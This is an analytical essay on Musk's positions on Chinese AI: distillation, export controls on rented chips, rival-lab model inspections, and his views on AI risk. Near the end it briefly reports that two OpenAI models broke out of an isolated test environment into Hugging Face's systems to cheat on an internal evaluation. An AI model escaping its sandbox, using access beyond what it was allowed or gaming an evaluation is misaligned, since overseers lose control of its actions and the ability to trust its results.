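In September, Anthropic raised its count of suspected exchanges to nearly 200 million (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). These allegations come from a competitor, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Moonshot told Chinese media in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to original improvements in its architecture. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*).

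Even Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges could have made a difference. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it had turned much smaller models into good reasoners with about 800,000 training examples, most of them written by R1. Improving a model already near the front of the field is harder, so the comparison shows only that a few million good answers are not trivial. SCSP adds that the gap's narrowing does not prove distillation was the cause, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

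Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies began to block distillation. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. 陳 reports that Moonshot has meanwhile turned to Google's and Meta's models because it has become harder to collect data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but if a lack of distilled data helped delay a release, the data must have been useful. Musk is probably right that Chinese developers are unusually efficient, but he probably gives them too much credit for it.

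### The November 2026 rule and the next Chinese models

Asked on X in June 2026 when China would have a model to match Claude Fable 5, Musk answered "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026) notes that Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2, which by the company's own benchmarks came close to models Anthropic had launched in April and May.

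Tang's confidence now looks misplaced. Kimi K3 is five points short of Fable 5 on the Epoch index. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like a model with two to three trillion. That efficiency claim does not establish that the model matches Fable 5. GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is more likely to match it. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a source told Reuters that new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A release in that quarter would fall within Musk's window, though Fable 5 will be more than half a year old by then.

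The restrictions took effect on 19 November and apply to American chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls this way (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 750 H100s. DeepSeek used nearly three times that many chips to train V3. Operators cannot avoid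 the limit by splitting the work between sites that function as one system, and those already above it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power to train its models and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company loses all foreign computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. According to 陳, Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It has rented more capacity in Europe and is considering Chinese chips for training, but sources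 doubt that domestic supply can make up the shortfall.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the delay could be up to nine months relative to competitors, nearly twice the lag suggested by Kimi K3's score. How long the delay lasts will depend on whether smuggled chips can replace rented ones and on enforcement, since a supplier who does not know who the final customer is may not need a licence.

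*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China has built from its own chips, talent and data from those it has derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. Musk's forecast is about the first kind, and the gap between published models may understate how far China still has to go on these. The US chip curbs could help prove him right in the long run. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect them to reduce China's access to chips for now, but also to give Beijing another reason to speed up the development of its own.

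## What does Musk think the United States should do about Chinese AI?

Musk wants the United States to outbuild China because he doubts that bans can hold the country back for long. He also wants Chinese companies to help check the most powerful models before release.

Musk worried about AI rivalry between countries long before DeepSeek existed. In a September 2017 tweet, he named China and Russia and wrote that a race between countries for the best AI was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) reported the warning in Fortune. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) quotes a follow-up in which he said that an AI, rather than a head of government, might start the war with a pre-emptive strike.

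After visiting Beijing in spring 2023, Musk said he had discussed AI risks with senior officials and understood that China would begin to regulate the technology. He later recalled telling them that a superintelligence built in China would threaten the government's hold on power. China brought in rules for generative AI in August 2023, but its internet regulator had published a draft in April, before Musk's trip.

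### Banning Chinese models

Some officials in the Trump administration want to ban American companies from using Chinese models. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk whether the government should do so. According to the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he replied that the United States could pass a ban but could not impose it on other countries. He said a ban "won't stop China from being the leader in AI", because he thinks leadership depends on chips and electricity.

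This is a sound argument about who will lead. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World draws a comparison with electric cars. A 100% tariff keeps Chinese cars almost entirely out of the American market, yet China makes about three-quarters of the world's electric cars.

But officials could also want a ban because they fear that Chinese software is insecure, or that cheap Chinese models will take the revenue American developers need for research. The blog raises the second concern by describing a possible future in which American businesses have all switched from OpenAI and Anthropic to Chinese open-weight models. Musk addresses neither concern in his answer to Beddoes.

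### Export controls

东方财富网 reported in its headline that Musk considers US export controls of limited use, which goes further than he did. The remarks it cites are mostly about banning Chinese models. Musk blames the controls for China's current chip shortage but expects China to overcome it, so he must think the controls are working now but will not work indefinitely.

Musk had been more explicit in his February interview with Patel and John Collison. Collison asked whether sanctions alone explained why China had not matched TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips. "Yeah," Musk said, adding that China would otherwise be making vast numbers of chips. He expected China to make "pretty compelling chips in three or four years".

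Later in the conversation Collison suggested that export bans had been effective and asked whether there should be more of them. Musk did not say yes or no. He replied that China was very advanced in most areas of manufacturing and estimated, as an example, that it refines twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. He seems to have meant that a ban works only on things the other country cannot make, and that few such things are left. China can also retaliate. In April 2025 Musk told investors that Chinese curbs on rare-earth magnets had affected Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot (Lim, 2025, *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world's top 10*).

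Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has much more confidence in chip controls. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, an account of a panel at Davos, reports that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both favoured restricting sales of advanced chips to China to preserve a strategic advantage and gain time for safety work. Amodei had argued for controls at greater length in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected the best models to need millions of chips within two or three years, and thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. He argued that even a temporary American lead might become permanent, because AI can help build better AI.

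Musk's objection that controls will not stop China does not refute Amodei's argument, which requires only that they delay China at the right time. Musk's own forecasts support Amodei's argument. He expects good Chinese chips around 2029 or 2030 and AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence around 2031, so controls would hold China back for most of the years before AI reaches that level. Musk's best reply is that he doubts humans will still control AI in ten years, in which case neither country would keep the advantage for long.

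Alexandr Wang, whose claim about DeepSeek's chips Musk answered with "Obviously", describes the AI contest with China as a war. That same month, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win it. Musk agrees with Wang's call for much more computing capacity and energy. But in his 2017 tweet, Musk treated the contest itself as the danger, and his plan for joint safety checks would make little sense between countries at war.

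His "Obviously" is compatible with his later position. If DeepSeek had needed banned chips and obtained them, the controls were being evaded, but stricter enforcement would have hurt the company. Someone can believe that and still think China will eventually make its own chips. Musk has not made clear whether he would tighten the controls, keep them as they are or drop them.

### Letting rivals inspect each other's models

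Musk's safety proposal builds on one that Hassabis published on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explain that Hassabis wants a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

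Musk called this "a thoughtful framework", Fortune (2026) reported. He told The Economist that he had talked to Hassabis for a few hours before the essay appeared and had recommended a quicker first step. Under his proposal, the leading companies would hold a call every week or two about safety and security. Before any of them released a model far more capable than existing ones, its competitors would have a week or two to test it through an API, which would let them send requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. They would report problems to the developer and suggest fixes. If the model was very dangerous and the developer did nothing, the competitors would alert the government, which could limit the release.

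Musk thought the arrangement for reporting risks should probably include Chinese companies working on frontier AI, and said that only the American and Chinese governments could act on a warning. The Economist summarised this as reporting risks to both Washington and Beijing, but Musk's own words don't specify whether a warning would go to both governments or only to the one with authority over the developer.

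| | Hassabis | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | An industry-funded standards body | Rival developers |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days | One or two weeks |
| Role of China | Not a founder, since the US would lead | Chinese developers take part |
| Response to a serious risk | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Rivals alert a government |

Musk prefers competitors as inspectors because they understand the technology better than officials do and have a strong incentive to find faults. He cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. He said that Amazon, rather than anyone in government, recognised the danger and called the White House. He also compared his plan to the American film industry's rating system. That comparison fits Hassabis's plan better, because the film raters are parents who do not work for rival studios.

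Competitors have a motive to exaggerate faults as well as find them, since a warning could delay a rival's product. They might also understate each other's faults to avoid retaliation. Musk's plan includes no neutral party other than a government to settle such disputes.

Theft is a harder problem. Beddoes asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI would expect Musk to steal his ideas, and Musk answered that rivals would only test the model, not take it away. But access for testing is all a rival needs to distill a model, as Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies illustrate. Capping the number of requests would limit the copying but also make the inspection less thorough.

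Models like Mythos add a security risk, because Chinese inspectors would have a week or two with a tool for finding weaknesses in American software, possibly before anyone had fixed them. Beddoes noted that the US government had used the threat of export controls to prevent a wide release of Mythos, so it is unlikely to let Chinese companies try the next such model first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for any international body, which leaves Musk fairly isolated in wanting Chinese developers as equal participants.

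Nothing would compel labs to join the peer review Musk proposes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that six large American companies already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but do not show each other unreleased models. xAI is not a member of the forum. Beijing would also have to restrict a Chinese company on the word of its American competitors, and Washington would have to restrict an American company on the word of Chinese ones. A warning about an open-weight model would have to come before people download it, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

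Some dangers arise well before a model is released, so a check just before release would come too late to prevent them. In the week the interview appeared, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk had recorded the interview before the disclosure.

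It is also unclear who at xAI would inspect competitors' models. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, cited former employees who told The Verge that the company no longer had a working safety team. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed such teams as a way to reassure outsiders, but looking for hidden dangers in a competitor's model within a week is specialised work.

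Regular calls between the companies could start soon because they would take little effort and reveal little information. Chinese access to unreleased American models is the least likely part of the plan.

### Electricity, robots and orbit

When Collison asked Musk which policies he would change, Musk started with electricity. He told Patel and Collison that the government should remove anything that limits output, unless doing so would be very bad for the environment. He called the tariffs on imported solar panels "nuts" and said they were several hundred percent. He said it would be much easier to run Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, on solar power without the tariffs.

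Musk does not oppose all tariffs, and said they were sometimes necessary to protect domestic industry from another country's subsidies. The US government gives this reason for many of its solar tariffs. Musk could reply that cheap electricity is worth more to the United States than a solar industry, but he did not make that argument.

His second remedy is humanoid robots. He argued that America "can't win on the human front" because China has four times as many people and, in his opinion, they work harder. Robots could build and staff the refineries that the United States lacks. He said that American mines currently send rare-earth ore to China, which refines it and sends it back inside motor parts.

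Patel objected that producing a million robots takes the manufacturing capacity that the robots are supposed to provide. Musk thought a small number of them could soon help build more. Yet he had said earlier in the interview that production would begin "agonizingly slow", because Optimus uses custom parts that have no existing supply chain. The magnet shortage of 2025 also showed that the robots, which are meant to reduce American dependence on China, need Chinese materials. Zvi rejects the premise that America will run out of workers, noting that many people would gladly immigrate to do these jobs and that China has a very low birth rate and high youth unemployment.

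The third remedy is to put data centres in orbit. Musk says a solar panel there produces about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries for the night. In February 2026 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, and that in five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. Patel calculated that launching 100 gigawatts a year, equal to a fifth of average US electricity use, would take around 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, or more than one an hour. Musk accepted the figure and said airlines operate far more flights than that.

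Zvi rejected the 36-month forecast, citing a prediction market that gave it a 19% chance. He also argued that America's flat electricity output is a policy choice. If so, permits, power plants and the batteries Musk recommends would be a surer way to compete over the next few years than thousands of rocket launches.

Success in orbit would also change the argument about export controls. Musk told The Economist that once moving to orbit had solved the power problem, chips would again be the limit on AI outside China. American companies would then want every advanced chip they could get, and selling any to China would hurt them more than it does now.

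### If nobody can stop AI

In 2025, Musk said on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast that there was a 10–20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. When Beddoes reminded him of this estimate, he told her the risk was "not zero", but did not repeat or withdraw the figure. She asked whether he would board a rocket with the same chance of blowing up. He said yes, and added that with AI one can't do anything about it. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he says in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a shorter version of the interview. In 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. He now thinks that people should perhaps not press a stop button even if one existed, because he considers abundance for everyone the most likely outcome.

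This fits his view that bans won't stop China, and it leaves room for inspections that make a bad outcome less likely. It fits less well with his remark that the American and Chinese governments can limit a dangerous release. If they could block one model together, they could in principle block others. A joint halt would be very hard to negotiate and verify, but that doesn't make it impossible.

In August 2026 Musk gave another reason for continuing to build AI. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report by The Information that Musk spoke to staff at a meeting at Cursor, which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. Landymore finds this senseless, since it should not matter who builds AI that nobody can control.

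Musk told Patel in February that he thinks people will be unable to control a much more intelligent AI but may be able to give it good values, above all curiosity and a commitment to truth. If so, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and a Chinese lead ought to alarm him. Yet he seems much calmer about one than Amodei does. Inspections might expose dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model, but they would not resolve this inconsistency because they would give Musk no say over the model's values.

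### His commercial interests

Musk would benefit from much of what he recommends, including the robots and rockets. Tesla and SpaceX are also both working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. Mutual inspection would give xAI an early look at models from Anthropic, which Musk calls the current leader in AI.

He also has reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing. Tesla has made cars in Shanghai since 2019, and it needed a Chinese licence to get magnets for Optimus. A commentary in Fortune (2021) argued that people should pay little attention to predictions about China from Musk and other executives with so much at stake there.

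Not all of Musk's positions serve his companies. He opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though it would remove some of Grok's cheapest competitors from the American market. Solar tariffs would protect the cell factories he is planning, but for now they also raise the price of panels he might buy.

Musk's interests matter most where outsiders have to rely on his judgement, on questions such as the future cost of orbital data centres or how fast Tesla can build robots. They matter much less to his case against banning Chinese models, because anyone can see that an American law would not stop companies in other countries from using the models.
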